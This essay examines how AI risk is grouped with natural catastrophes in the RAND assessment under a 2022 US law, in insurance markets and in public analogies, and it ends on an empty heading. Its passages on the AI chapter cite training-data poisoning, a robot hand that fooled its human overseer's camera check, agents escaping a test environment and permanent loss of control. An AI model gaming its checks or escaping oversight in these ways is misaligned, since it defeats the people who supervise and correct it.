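The assessment, which the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA commissioned from RAND, came out about ten months late. RAND announced it on 31 October 2024 in the newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024). Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024) called it an excellent starting point.

Grouping the hazards together did cause a problem here, because Congress set one timetable for hazards that change at very different speeds. The next assessment isn't due until the 2030s. That schedule is reasonable for supervolcanoes, whose odds will hardly have changed by then, but poor for AI. RAND's literature search ended in September 2023, so the government's only assessment under the Act predates all the AI incidents of 2026. Pielke recommends an update every year or two.

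By December 2026, there was no public sign that officials had finished the response annex or held the exercise meant to test it. They may have done so privately, since governments don't publish all their emergency plans. But the Act makes delay easy because it sets no deadline for the annex. The exercise is due within a year of the annex's completion, so that one-year period may not have begun.

The government began a National Level Exercise in April 2026 to test how well federal, state and private organisations work together. Legis1, which covers Congress, does not connect the exercise to the Act, and reports that the government has no formal system for tracking lessons from such exercises.

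Meanwhile, the Trump administration changed direction on emergency planning. The White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), a March executive order, called for a review of the main preparedness policies to "move away from an all-hazards approach". It also ordered a National Risk Register within 240 days, though it is unclear whether officials met that deadline. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) followed in June 2026. According to Mary Scott Nabers' *White House plan targets stronger infrastructure, disaster preparedness* (2026), the strategy moves resources from preparing for every possible threat to the risks officials consider most significant.

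The order also treats preparedness as mainly a job for state and local governments, with federal support. This fits badly with the Act, which requires planners to assume that a catastrophe has left those governments largely unable to function.

FEMA's future is uncertain too. It has followed an all-hazards approach since 1979, but President Trump has suggested dissolving it in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026). In May 2026 a review council proposed major changes to its aid programmes. If officials have neglected the response annex, many possible explanations have nothing to do with how anyone classified AI.

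### Why RAND did not rank the hazards

In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) assess six hazards for the government. Five come directly from the Act. AI is the sixth because the department and FEMA asked RAND to focus on it. They cover engineered viruses in the chapter on pandemics.

The Act called for estimates of likelihood, but the RAND researchers chose not to centre their work on probabilities because there was too little evidence about some of the hazards. AI is new, supereruptions are extremely rare, and scientists understand little about how the climate might change abruptly. The researchers doubted that expert estimates would help much when the experts had so little evidence.

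They still reported numbers where they found them. For asteroids, they gave average intervals between impacts. For AI, they cited surveys in which the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 5% in 2016 and 2022, and at 2% in a slightly different survey in 2019. They treated these figures as evidence of what AI researchers believe. They themselves considered the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain and dependent on human decisions about safety and use. The summary therefore lists AI as an endogenous risk in the same column that gives the average intervals between asteroid impacts.

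Their other reason was that the hazards arise in such different ways that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". They sorted the hazards into three groups instead:

| How the risk arises | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Rare natural processes that caused catastrophes long before humans existed | Supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets |
| Human processes that people have lived with for decades or centuries, but which are changing | Pandemics, climate change, nuclear war |
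| New human processes, as people pursue their goals | AI |

AI has a group to itself, as far from asteroids as the scheme allows.

The assessment treats the six hazards as hard to compare and does not rank them, which gives little help to someone dividing a budget among them. Its summary says that global catastrophic risk has been increasing overall but gives no figure for the total, although the Act called for one. Willis and colleagues instead recommend that governments write ordinary emergency plans where the evidence is good and the damage would be regional, as with small asteroids. Where the uncertainty is deep, as with AI, they recommend testing possible strategies against many imagined futures and keeping the ones that do reasonably well in most of them.

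The AI chapter starts from the premise that AI, unlike an asteroid, has no physical effect of its own and mostly makes other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire". It might help someone design a pathogen, for example, or mislead officials during a nuclear crisis.

The chapter also discusses adaptive opponents at length. It explains how attackers can corrupt a model by slipping bad examples into its training data, even if these make up only 0.1% of the total, and how stickers on a stop sign can fool a driverless car. It also describes a robot hand trained to grab a ball, with a human observer judging by camera whether it had succeeded. Although no one was attacking the system, the robot learned to get around this check by hovering its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only looked as if it had grabbed it.

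The weakest passage is about AI taking control from people. The researchers found no compelling evidence that this could happen within 30 years, and called such scenarios thought exercises. They cite an article about AI consciousness and a paper on whether sudden jumps in models' abilities are real, but neither is about a takeover. Since then, AI agents have escaped from a test environment and broken into companies' systems. Those incidents are far from a takeover, but whether people can control AI systems is now partly a practical question.

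### Net risk

The assessment also accounts for AI's usefulness by using what Willis and colleagues call net risk, the risk that remains after allowing for the benefits of its source and for anything people do to reduce it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's AI system would cause 30 deaths a year through errors and prevent 100 by catching diseases early. Human checks would avoid 20 of the 30 deaths. The remaining risk is then 10 deaths a year, and subtracting the 100 deaths prevented gives a net risk of minus 90. An asteroid has no benefits to subtract, so the researchers consider net risk much less relevant there.

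The scholarly lists had no heading for the benefits a danger might also have. A government assessment that covered both AI and asteroids discussed these benefits explicitly and used asteroids to explain the point.

Net risk is harder to use for catastrophes than for hospital software because it requires a probability, and the researchers thought nobody could give a reliable one for an AI catastrophe. A net figure can also hide who gains and who loses, since the patients the software saves are not the ones it kills.

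### The four stages of mitigation

For each hazard, the assessment lists possible measures at four stages, taken from Granger Morgan's framework for managing risks that technology creates. The template used for all the hazards therefore did not come from the study of natural disasters.

One example is a severe solar storm that threatens the power grid. People could avoid the danger by using less electricity, or protect the equipment from damage. They could limit the effects with spare transformers and small local grids. They could also store food and fund repair crews to help with recovery.

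The table below shows the measures for AI and asteroids.

| Stage | AI | Asteroids and comets |
|---|---|---|
| Make the event less likely | Develop safe and trustworthy systems; pause development until safety protocols exist | Find objects early, then deflect or break them up |
| Interrupt the process that leads to harm | Assess the risk of each use; keep humans overseeing high-risk decisions; monitor systems after release; be able to modify them or roll them back | The same |
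| Make the effects less severe | Blank | Break up the object; warn and evacuate people; make society more resilient |
| Respond and recover | "Not applicable" | Coordinate planetary defence; prepare evacuations; make society more resilient |

The severity cell was probably left blank by oversight, not because nothing would make an AI catastrophe less severe. The AI chapter says that only response and recovery are inapplicable, because there are too many undefined ways in which a catastrophe could unfold. It gives no reason for leaving severity blank, and it discusses measures that would fit there, such as rolling back a faulty system or improving security for power plants and water systems, which can limit the damage after it has begun.

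"Not applicable" is also hard to defend. Elsewhere in the assessment, Willis and colleagues write that stronger civil defence, government capacity and social resilience would help with many, and possibly all, of the six risks. Not knowing how a catastrophe will unfold is also a common reason to prepare in general ways.

RAND listed AI beside natural hazards but did not treat it as one. The AI column starts with measures for developers, namely safer design and a pause in development, rather than evacuations and food stores, and its gap is in response. The supervolcano column has the opposite gap, because nobody knows a credible way to prevent an eruption, but people can evacuate and rebuild. Using the same four questions for each hazard made these differences and gaps easy to see.

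This is good evidence against the simple claim that grouping hides what is distinctive about AI. But it is only one assessment, and RAND had two AI specialists, a long report and a framework designed for technology, while an official who sees only a one-page list of threats has none of these.

A bigger problem is that the only plan the Act orders is for response and recovery, the stage that its assessment called inapplicable to AI. The measures that the assessment recommended for AI were preventive, and the Act gave nobody the power to carry them out. It also didn't require anyone to use RAND's explanation of how AI differs from an asteroid. The researchers noted one preventive rule from outside the Act, a 2023 executive order that made developers share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

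### The case for preparing for many hazards at once

All-hazards planning makes sense mainly because some measures reduce losses from several hazards at once, though a spacecraft for deflecting asteroids does little against any other hazard. Suppose an emergency water reserve would cost a town 10 units of money and cut the expected losses from floods, storms, earthquakes and cyberattacks by 3 units each. Specialists in any one of these hazards would reject the reserve, because it costs more than it saves on their hazard. But the total savings are 12 units, so the reserve is worth building. RAND's researchers make a similar argument, and add that such measures offer some protection against dangers that nobody has thought of.

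In *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Rumtin Sepasspour argues that governments should address catastrophic risks together as well as individually. Jared Brown, who heads the catastrophic risk nonprofit Global Shield, gave Congress an example in *The DPA and Preparing the Nation for Global Catastrophic Risk* (2025). He pointed out that US plans for wars, pandemics, terrorist attacks and earthquakes all rely on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government get essential goods before other buyers and pay companies to make more of them.

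Brown also described how a general power can create false confidence. Planners often assume that if something runs short, the government will order more and industry will produce it, even though companies can't fill an order without the factories to do so. He wanted agencies to plan with companies in advance and to train private experts who could join the government during a crisis. His examples do not include AI, but such training might be especially useful for AI because many of the people who understand the most capable systems work for the companies that build them.

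Another argument for preparation starts from AI itself. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues note that restricting a dangerous capability gets harder as more developers become able to build it, and that restrictions also block its good uses. They therefore want society to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread, in addition to controlling which systems companies build. Their conclusion resembles advice about storms, but it depends on AI being useful and easy to copy.

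The main argument against all-hazards planning is that a government with limited money can spread it too thinly to prepare adequately for any one hazard. The White House's shift towards the most significant risks responds to that concern. But choosing those risks requires some idea of their relative size, and RAND had just advised against comparing the six mainly by probability. If officials choose wrongly, they will have only their general preparations to rely on. The two approaches can also coexist, since a country can keep a common reserve of food and still write a separate plan for pandemics.

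### An AI-caused blackout

The assessment describes how AI could contribute to a large power cut. Grid operators could use AI to forecast demand, and an attacker could then send customers fake discount offers that push their electricity use into peak hours. The resulting outages could spread widely and affect hospitals.

In the first few days after an AI cyberattack cut the power, people would need much the same things as after a solar storm. Stored food, clean water and local microgrids would help in both cases, so disaster response clearly applies to this kind of AI catastrophe. Spare transformers might not help, because a cyberattack can cut the power without damaging the transformers that a solar storm can burn out.

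Restoring power could be harder after an attack than after a solar storm. A storm ends by itself, but an attacker may still be inside the control system, so engineers have to find out how the attacker got in before they can trust the software again. An attacker could also cut the power a second time before anyone has restocked. A town with enough food and fuel for 14 days would get through a 10-day outage, whatever the cause, but would run out four days into a second 10-day outage.

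Federal disaster law could also complicate the response. The Stafford Act, the main US law on disaster relief, defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe or, regardless of cause, a fire, flood or explosion. Under broader earlier law, President Carter declared emergencies over toxic waste at Love Canal in 1978 and the arrival of Cuban refugees in 1980. The Congressional Research Service describes the dispute that followed over whether disaster law should cover such events.

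An AI-caused blackout might not count as a major disaster under the Stafford Act unless it caused a fire or explosion. The president could still send FEMA, which deployed eleven times in 2022 and 2023 for incidents outside that law. The 2022 Act avoids this problem because its response plan covers any "natural or man-made disaster" of sufficient size.

### Permanent loss of control

Food stockpiles keep people alive until supplies recover, for example when harvests resume after a volcanic eruption has darkened the sky. If AI systems had permanently taken control of the economy and the government, the food would eventually run out with no recovery to follow. A hostile AI system could also target the survivors' supplies.

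Some responses might still prevent a temporary loss of control from becoming permanent. Staff could disconnect networks, shut down data centres and run water plants by hand. These measures are specific to AI, and a town that had prepared only for floods would probably not have practised them. They are also more useful in a sudden emergency than in a slow one. If people handed over decisions to AI a few at a time, they might never think to open the stockpile or shut the systems down. Bernardi and colleagues include this gradual loss of control among their examples, but adapting to it would have to start well before anything looked like a disaster.

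A single budget line for AI could hide the difference between an AI-caused blackout and a permanent loss of control. Suppose the blackout has a 10% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 100, while the loss of control has a 1% chance and would cause a loss of 10,000. The expected losses are 10 and 100, for a total of 110. A stockpile that halved the damage from the blackout would reduce that total by 5, while cutting the chance of losing control by a tenth would reduce it by 10. The stockpile could still be worth buying, especially since it would also help after storms. But an official who bought it and then marked AI as dealt with would leave more than 95% of the expected loss in place.

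## How do insurers treat AI compared with natural catastrophes?

An official list can leave "AI" undefined, but insurers have to decide which losses to cover and what to charge. They also have long experience with storms and earthquakes, so their contracts are a practical test of whether people who list AI beside natural catastrophes treat it like one.

### What makes a risk insurable

A risk is easiest to insure when losses are accidental and don't all happen together, and when the insurer can estimate how often they happen and could survive the largest of them. House fires mostly meet these conditions. A single hurricane can damage thousands of houses, but insurers still cover hurricanes by spreading their policies over many regions and buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers.

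Insurers set prices for storm cover using catastrophe models, which combine hazard, exposure and damage. A model simulates thousands of years of possible storms, calculates the wind speed at each place, and estimates what share of their value the insured buildings there would lose. If a simulated storm hits a town with $1 billion of insured houses, and houses of that type lose 8% of their value on average at that wind speed, the loss is $80 million. Repeating this for every storm gives the average yearly loss, which is the starting point for premiums. It also gives the loss to expect once in 100 or 250 years, which helps the insurer decide how much money to keep in reserve.

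Asteroids hardly affect these calculations. A typical American home policy covers damage from falling objects, including small meteorites, and claims are too rare to change the price. A large impact could bankrupt many insurers, but Nugent and colleagues estimate the chance of one by an asteroid over 140 metres at 1 in 11,000 per year, far rarer than a 1-in-250-year event. Insurers have given solar storms more attention. Insurance Post's *Lloyd's predicts potential $2.4trn extreme space weather loss* reports a scenario from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, in which a solar storm costs the world economy $2.4 trillion over five years.

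A catastrophe model for AI would need the same three parts, and insurers lack good data for all of them. Insurers know where their policyholders' houses are, but they may not know which AI models those policyholders use. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents depend on the same few suppliers. They want modelling firms to write AI disaster scenarios with estimated losses, as the firms already do for cyberattacks.

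The hazard is also changing quickly. Trout and colleagues built rough indices of AI incidents and AI use from 2023 to 2025. Incidents about doubled each year, while use grew about four and a half times a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80% over the two years. They warn that the data are noisy and mix very different kinds of incident. The largest losses seem to be growing. In 2022 a chatbot invented a refund policy that Air Canada later had to honour. By 2025 Google faced a lawsuit over false AI search results that allegedly cost a solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

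Insurers can sometimes cover a risk that has only a short record. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers were pricing the risk of nuclear accidents remarkably accurately by the 1970s with very little data, partly because they employed engineers and inspected the plants. AI insurers could similarly test a customer's system before covering it. They would have to repeat the tests often, though, because a company can change its AI model several times during a one-year policy.

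### One failure, 10,000 claims

Correlation is probably the biggest difference between insuring many AI systems and insuring many houses. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a loss of 1 during the year. The expected total is 100. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from 100, is

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

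If all the customers rely on one AI model, and the only danger is that it fails for everyone at once, the expected total is still 100. But the standard deviation is now

10,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 995

The middle row of the table divides the customers equally among three models that fail independently.

| Source of the losses | Expected total | Standard deviation | A bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent failures | 100 | 10 | About 125, once in a century |
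| Three AI models | 100 | 574 | At least 3,333, about three times a century |
| One AI model | 100 | 995 | 10,000, once in a century |

An insurer that collected 130 in premiums would almost always have enough to pay independent claims. If the claims all depended on one shared model, it would make a profit in 99 years out of 100 and owe 10,000 in the other, so it might have an excellent record before going bankrupt.

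When claims are independent, selling more policies makes the insurer safer, because doubling the number of policies doubles the expected total but raises the standard deviation only from 10 to 14. If the policyholders all rely on one shared model, the standard deviation doubles too.

By Trout and colleagues' count, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a change by one of them can reach a huge number of customers at once. In 2025, for example, OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because many people found it sycophantic. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike set off a worldwide computer outage that involved no AI failure but cost the United States tens of billions of dollars.

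Real AI losses are less correlated than in the one-model example. Each supplier offers several models with different weaknesses, and most developers keep a backup from another supplier. But some problems could affect all the suppliers at once, such as a trick that gets past every model's safeguards or a court ruling that makes developers liable for more kinds of harm. A storm insurer can offset policies in Florida with policies in Japan, but an AI insurer can't rely on geography in the same way because companies in both places may use the same model.

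### Opinions and modelled losses

Insurers publish lists of risks, several of which place AI near natural catastrophes. The Allianz Risk Barometer for 2026 is based on a vote by 3,338 risk management experts (Allianz, 2026). AXA's Future Risks Report surveys experts and the public (Ipsos, 2026). For its SONAR report, Swiss Re selects emerging risks by scanning for new developments (Swiss Re, 2025). Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies instead model the economic losses from nine disaster scenarios (Lloyd's).

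| List | Where AI appears | How it treats AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Barometer, 2026 | Second, behind cyber incidents; natural catastrophes are fifth | Business risk, including liability and misinformation | Opinion |
| Future Risks Report, 2026 | First among experts, second among the public | Risk to society, grouped with big data | Opinion |
| SONAR, 2025 | One of several emerging risks | Possible source of new insurance claims | Expert selection |
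| Systemic risk scenarios | Could contribute to the cyberattack scenario | Possible cause of a catastrophic loss | Modelled loss of GDP |

Concern about AI has risen very quickly in the surveys. AI ranked tenth on Allianz's list in 2025 and fourth among AXA's experts. The *19th Annual Survey of Emerging Risks* (Bean and Hall, 2026) also reports AI among the leading concerns in insurance and finance.

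In *AI Risk*, Allianz reports few clearly confirmed AI losses and says that AI would not rank among the most significant causes of loss on today's claims alone. Natural catastrophes fell from third to fifth in its survey after a quiet hurricane season, although Allianz notes that insured catastrophe losses reached $100 billion for the sixth year in a row. Someone who expects AI losses to grow could still reasonably rank AI above storms, because the survey covers worries about next year rather than last year's claims.

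The Lloyd's scenarios estimate losses to the world economy over five years. Much of that loss is uninsured, so the estimates don't show how much insurers would pay. The headline loss is $3.5 trillion for a cyberattack on a payment system and $13.6 trillion for a pandemic. The pandemic estimates range from $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion depending on severity, according to Lloyd's (2024). Lloyd's keeps this research separate from the disaster scenarios that its members must work through.

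### What insurers put in their contracts

Most insurance that might pay for an AI accident doesn't mention AI. If a company's chatbot gives a customer harmful advice, the company might claim on its general liability, professional liability or cyber policy, depending on the harm. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 it accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Insurers had seldom charged for that risk, because they hadn't considered it when they wrote the policies.

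Many insurers are now removing cover for AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms in the United States, made available three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026) explains in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The second applies only to personal and advertising injury, and the third only to injuries and damage from products or completed work.

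By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and other large insurers had applied to use these forms or their own versions. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that 2,369 exclusion records were in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. The number of affected customers is harder to know, because an insurer with approval for an exclusion doesn't have to add it to every policy.

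The wording could affect many businesses outside the AI industry. Rosanes gives the example of a firm that uses AI to investigate workplace accidents. If the AI's output contributed to a later injury, the insurer might refuse the claim because the loss arose from generative AI, even though the firm bought the policy to cover injuries.

Insurers tend to exclude risks they can't price or spread, whether natural or not. Standard American home policies exclude floods and earthquakes, and customers who want that cover usually have to buy it separately. Excluding AI therefore doesn't necessarily mean that insurers object to the risk because people create it.

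Buying AI cover separately is still difficult. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, found no replacement cover from insurers operating under the states' usual licensing and price rules. Specialist insurers sell AI policies with limits of up to $50 million, but Trout and colleagues describe these as expensive and often narrow. They think cover worth billions of dollars is achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Trout works for a company that specialises in AI insurance, so this view is likely to be somewhat optimistic.

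Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures at the big model suppliers from these new policies for now. Such a policy could pay when one customer sets up an AI agent badly, but not when a faulty model harms thousands of customers at once. The exclusion limits the insurer's correlated losses by leaving customers to bear them. It may also be hard to apply, because without good technical records nobody may know whether the model or the customer's settings caused an error.

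Demand for cover has kept growing. In October 2026, Rosanes (2026) reported in *AI tops AXA's risk ranking* that policyholders were asking whether their existing insurance covered generative AI losses. The same month, Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the US administration supported using legal liability to enforce AI safety. Lawsuits can compensate victims only if somebody has the money to pay. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the US government to help develop an insurance market to make businesses more willing to use AI.

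### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Investors already take on some of the risk from hurricanes and earthquakes through catastrophe bonds. They put money into a special company, which holds it in safe assets and pays them interest. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of that money pays for the damage. Otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond ends.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI developers. The authors guess that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year. Investors usually demand several times the expected loss for taking an unfamiliar risk, so the authors add four to six times that 2%. The developer would then pay

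2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10 to 14%

of the bond's value each year. If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million.

The bonds are also meant to reward safety. Independent assessors would score each developer, and safer developers would pay less. A developer with a $100 million bond would save $4 million a year if its rate fell from 14% to 10%. That might pay for some extra testing, but it is a weak incentive for a company that could earn far more by releasing a model early.

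Deciding when to pay is harder for AI than for storms. A hurricane bond can pay when the wind at named weather stations passes a certain speed. This makes payment quick, but the wind may pass that speed and do little damage, or do a lot of damage without reaching it. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) cites the CrowdStrike outage as evidence that digital disasters have the same problem. AI Frontiers suggests that an AI bond might pay after an AI system gained access to more than a set amount of resources. Everyone can see a hurricane, but the developer might be the first to know that an AI system had done this and have a financial reason not to report it.

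An AI catastrophe would also probably make AI companies' shares fall sharply. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because storms have little effect on the stock market. An AI bond could lose money at the same time as their technology shares, so they might demand a higher rate than AI Frontiers assumes. Some could bet against technology shares to offset the loss.

Even if the bonds sold well, $500 million would cover only 1% of the damage from a $50 billion AI disaster, and Trout and colleagues expect almost no private cover for disasters that cost more than that. The AI Frontiers article argues that the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years. It also argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest a higher risk than developers had assumed. A lack of buyers could equally mean that investors didn't understand the bonds.

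### Making developers buy cover

Requiring AI companies by law to insure against the harm they might do would give them a stronger reason to be careful. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends compulsory insurance for developers of the most capable models, and strict liability for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, up to a set limit. One aim is to deal with companies that could not pay a large judgment themselves.

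In the earlier example, a developer with only $500 million to lose would skip $10 million of testing that made a $10 billion accident one percentage point less likely. Suppose that it has to buy insurance, and that the insurer lowers the premium by the full reduction in its expected payout:

| Required cover | Premium saved by testing |
|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million |
| $500 million | $5 million |
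| $1 billion | $10 million |
| $2 billion | $20 million |

The insurance alone makes testing worthwhile for a developer only when the required cover is above $1 billion, 20 times the largest limit in today's specialist policies. The insurer also has to know whether the developer tested and how much the testing helped. If the insurer charges everyone the same, cautious developers will pay too much, and where cover is voluntary they may go without, leaving the insurer with the riskier developers.

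Insurance can also make buyers less careful, which economists call moral hazard. If the developer bought $2 billion of cover at a price that didn't depend on its precautions, an accident would threaten its own $500 million only if the damages exceeded the cover. Testing could then save it even less money than before. Insurers limit moral hazard by making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting them, and charging careless ones more.

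Moral hazard also affects insurance against natural catastrophes, but less directly. A homeowner with storm insurance may put off repairing the roof, which makes the house more vulnerable without making storms more common. A careless AI developer, however, can make the hazard itself more likely.

Insurers can sometimes improve safety considerably. In the 1970s, American anaesthetists faced rising malpractice premiums. Their professional society and insurers began studying past claims together to find out what had gone wrong, and anaesthetists who followed the resulting advice paid 15 to 25% less. Deaths under anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues report that the programme is widely considered a major reason for the decline, though better equipment presumably helped too.

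The anaesthetists had thousands of operations to learn from, whereas insurers would be trying to prevent AI catastrophes that have never happened. Near misses would be useful evidence, but companies don't like to share them, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information. Trout and colleagues therefore want governments to require disclosure of serious incidents. They also expect insurers to struggle with criminal misuse, since criminals can adapt to whatever safeguards an insurer requires.

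Developers could also insure one another. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes a company owned by the leading AI developers that would set standards, review incidents and pay for safety research. Each member would have a financial reason to object to another's carelessness. But there are only a few such developers, so one very large claim could exhaust the company's funds.

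Another plan would make rivals pay any damages a failed developer couldn't cover, with riskier companies paying more. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests estimating each company's risk partly from its computing power and revenue. These are fairly easy to measure, but they mostly reflect company size, and more careful model testing wouldn't reduce either. The formula would need a direct measure of safety to reward precautions.

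### Nuclear and terrorism insurance

The proposals usually rely on the state to cover the largest losses that people could recover from. The United States already does this for nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act. Ordinary insurers cover the first $500 million or so, the nuclear industry covers about $13 billion more, and the government is responsible for the rest. According to Trout and colleagues, this arrangement gave insurers and electricity companies the confidence to enter the market and has made the government a modest profit.

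If the US government used the same amounts for an AI disaster that cost $100 billion, insurers would pay $0.5 billion, developers $13 billion and taxpayers $86.5 billion. The shares could differ, but someone would have to decide how much of the risk AI companies should pay for in advance. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could demand security measures, disclosure or premiums in return for its promise to cover losses.

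Nuclear plants are also easier to supervise than AI models. Inspectors know where every reactor is and can visit it, whereas people can copy a stolen or freely available model to computers anywhere in the world.

Terrorism insurance shows what can happen when nobody makes these arrangements in advance. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American policies covered terrorism at no separate charge. After the attacks, insurers withdrew the cover, as some are now doing with AI. Because banks and aircraft owners required insurance, construction projects stopped and airlines couldn't fly until governments intervened. Congress later created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which pays part of insurers' losses after a very large attack.

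That programme brought insurers back, but Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy, unlike the nuclear scheme, and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. An AI backstop could also create moral hazard if developers expected taxpayers to pay for their worst accidents. But refusing to create one might not solve the problem, because developers may expect a government to step in after a disaster whatever it said beforehand.

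Each year the US government asks insurers in its terrorism programme to estimate their losses from an imaginary attack, an exercise that might be useful for AI even without a subsidy. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants the government to do the same for severe AI risks. Insurers could estimate how much they would owe if, say, an AI-assisted attack shut down a region's hospitals for two weeks, without knowing how likely such an attack is. They would at least find out how many of their policies they would have to pay out on.

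### Why premiums can't price extinction

Suppose one AI system has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion accident, and another has a 1% chance of killing everyone. An insurer would charge at least $100 million to cover the first risk in full. It would have no financial reason to charge for the second, because nobody would be left to make a claim. A developer that considered only premiums would therefore choose the second system.

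Insurers couldn't price extinction from either AI or an asteroid, so the difficulty doesn't come from AI being artificial. But companies sell AI, and the missing price can encourage them to build more of it, while it has no effect on the number of asteroids.

Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, and suggest covering smaller risks that tend to accompany it. If the mistakes that let an AI agent break into a company's network could also lead to a permanent loss of control, an insurer that made developers fix them would reduce both risks. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and co-author, has argued that courts should award extra damages after a near miss to reflect the catastrophe that might have happened. This would give insurers a reason to charge for dangers that could never produce a claim themselves. But the extra damages can only help with systems that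 cause a smaller accident before a catastrophic one.

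## Does comparing AI to a natural disaster change what people think should be done?

Far more people hear someone on the news compare AI to an asteroid or a tidal wave than read risk registers or insurance surveys. If grouping AI with natural hazards misleads anyone, these news comparisons are a likely cause.

In a well-known example, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) asks readers to imagine that astronomers have found a large asteroid heading for Earth, and that half of them give it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He cites a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI similar odds, and complains that the main responses were denial, mockery and resignation, where you might expect a rush to deflect an asteroid. His title refers to a 2021 film in which scientists have a workable plan to save the Earth but can't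 compete with celebrity gossip and lobbyists.

Tegmark's comparison is about the size of the danger and how feebly people have responded to it. His remedies are for the people building AI. He supports a six-month pause in training the largest models and lists rules he thinks the industry has broken, such as not connecting powerful AI to the internet and not starting an arms race.

Tegmark has to stretch the asteroid analogy to cover AI's usefulness and the race with China. He mocks the first as "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable", an excuse that also comes up in the film *Don't Look Up*, and the second as "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first". Nobody makes either argument about real asteroids, so the essay is clearest about what is distinctive about AI where the analogy is most absurd. Someone who saw only the headline "MIT professor compares AI to a large asteroid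 moving toward Earth" (D'Cruze, 2023) would have missed this.

Different natural disasters may affect readers differently. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, said in 2024 that AI was hitting the job market like a tsunami, and that people and businesses had little time to get ready. She meant that the change was fast and large. But nobody can stop a tsunami, so the image suggests warning people and moving them to safety, whereas Tegmark's asteroid suggests preventing the impact.

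The most prominent public warning about AI makes almost no comparison to natural hazards. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) describes as the three most cited living scientists in the field. Nuclear war is man-made and involves adversaries, and both are partly true of pandemics. Governments already try to control both risks at the source, through arms treaties and laboratory safety rules. The statement doesn't specify a remedy, but *The Problem* quotes it as part of an argument that research labs are building the danger and that an aggressive enough policy could avert it.

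### Does the image excuse the builders?

Critics object that disaster language makes AI seem inevitable and its makers blameless. A company that warns of a coming disaster sounds like an outside observer, even if it is helping to build the technology it warns about. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has replied to warnings about extinction that people design and build AI, so it is not a natural phenomenon. He compares making AI safe to making aircraft safe.

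LeCun is right that people build AI, but this doesn't settle what they should do about its risks. He sees it as a reason for calm, because engineers have made jet engines very reliable. Dario Amodei also starts from the fact that the danger depends on what developers do, but he concludes that governments need the power to block dangerous models.

The charge of fatalism also doesn't fit Tegmark's essay well. The last excuse on his list is that superintelligence is inevitable, and he answers that there is "no better guarantee of failure than not even trying". The film he borrows from is about people who could have acted and didn't. He blames the companies' leaders only mildly, because he believes that they mean well but that competition makes it hard for them to slow down.

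Talk of extinction can also make people angrier with the people building AI. In September 2026, several Anthropic employees wrote online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within years. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, thinks nobody knows how to build such a machine, but he still criticized the company over these statements. This is only one person's reaction, though. The employees had also mentioned their own work, which someone comparing AI to a tsunami need not do.

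### The same harm with a different cause

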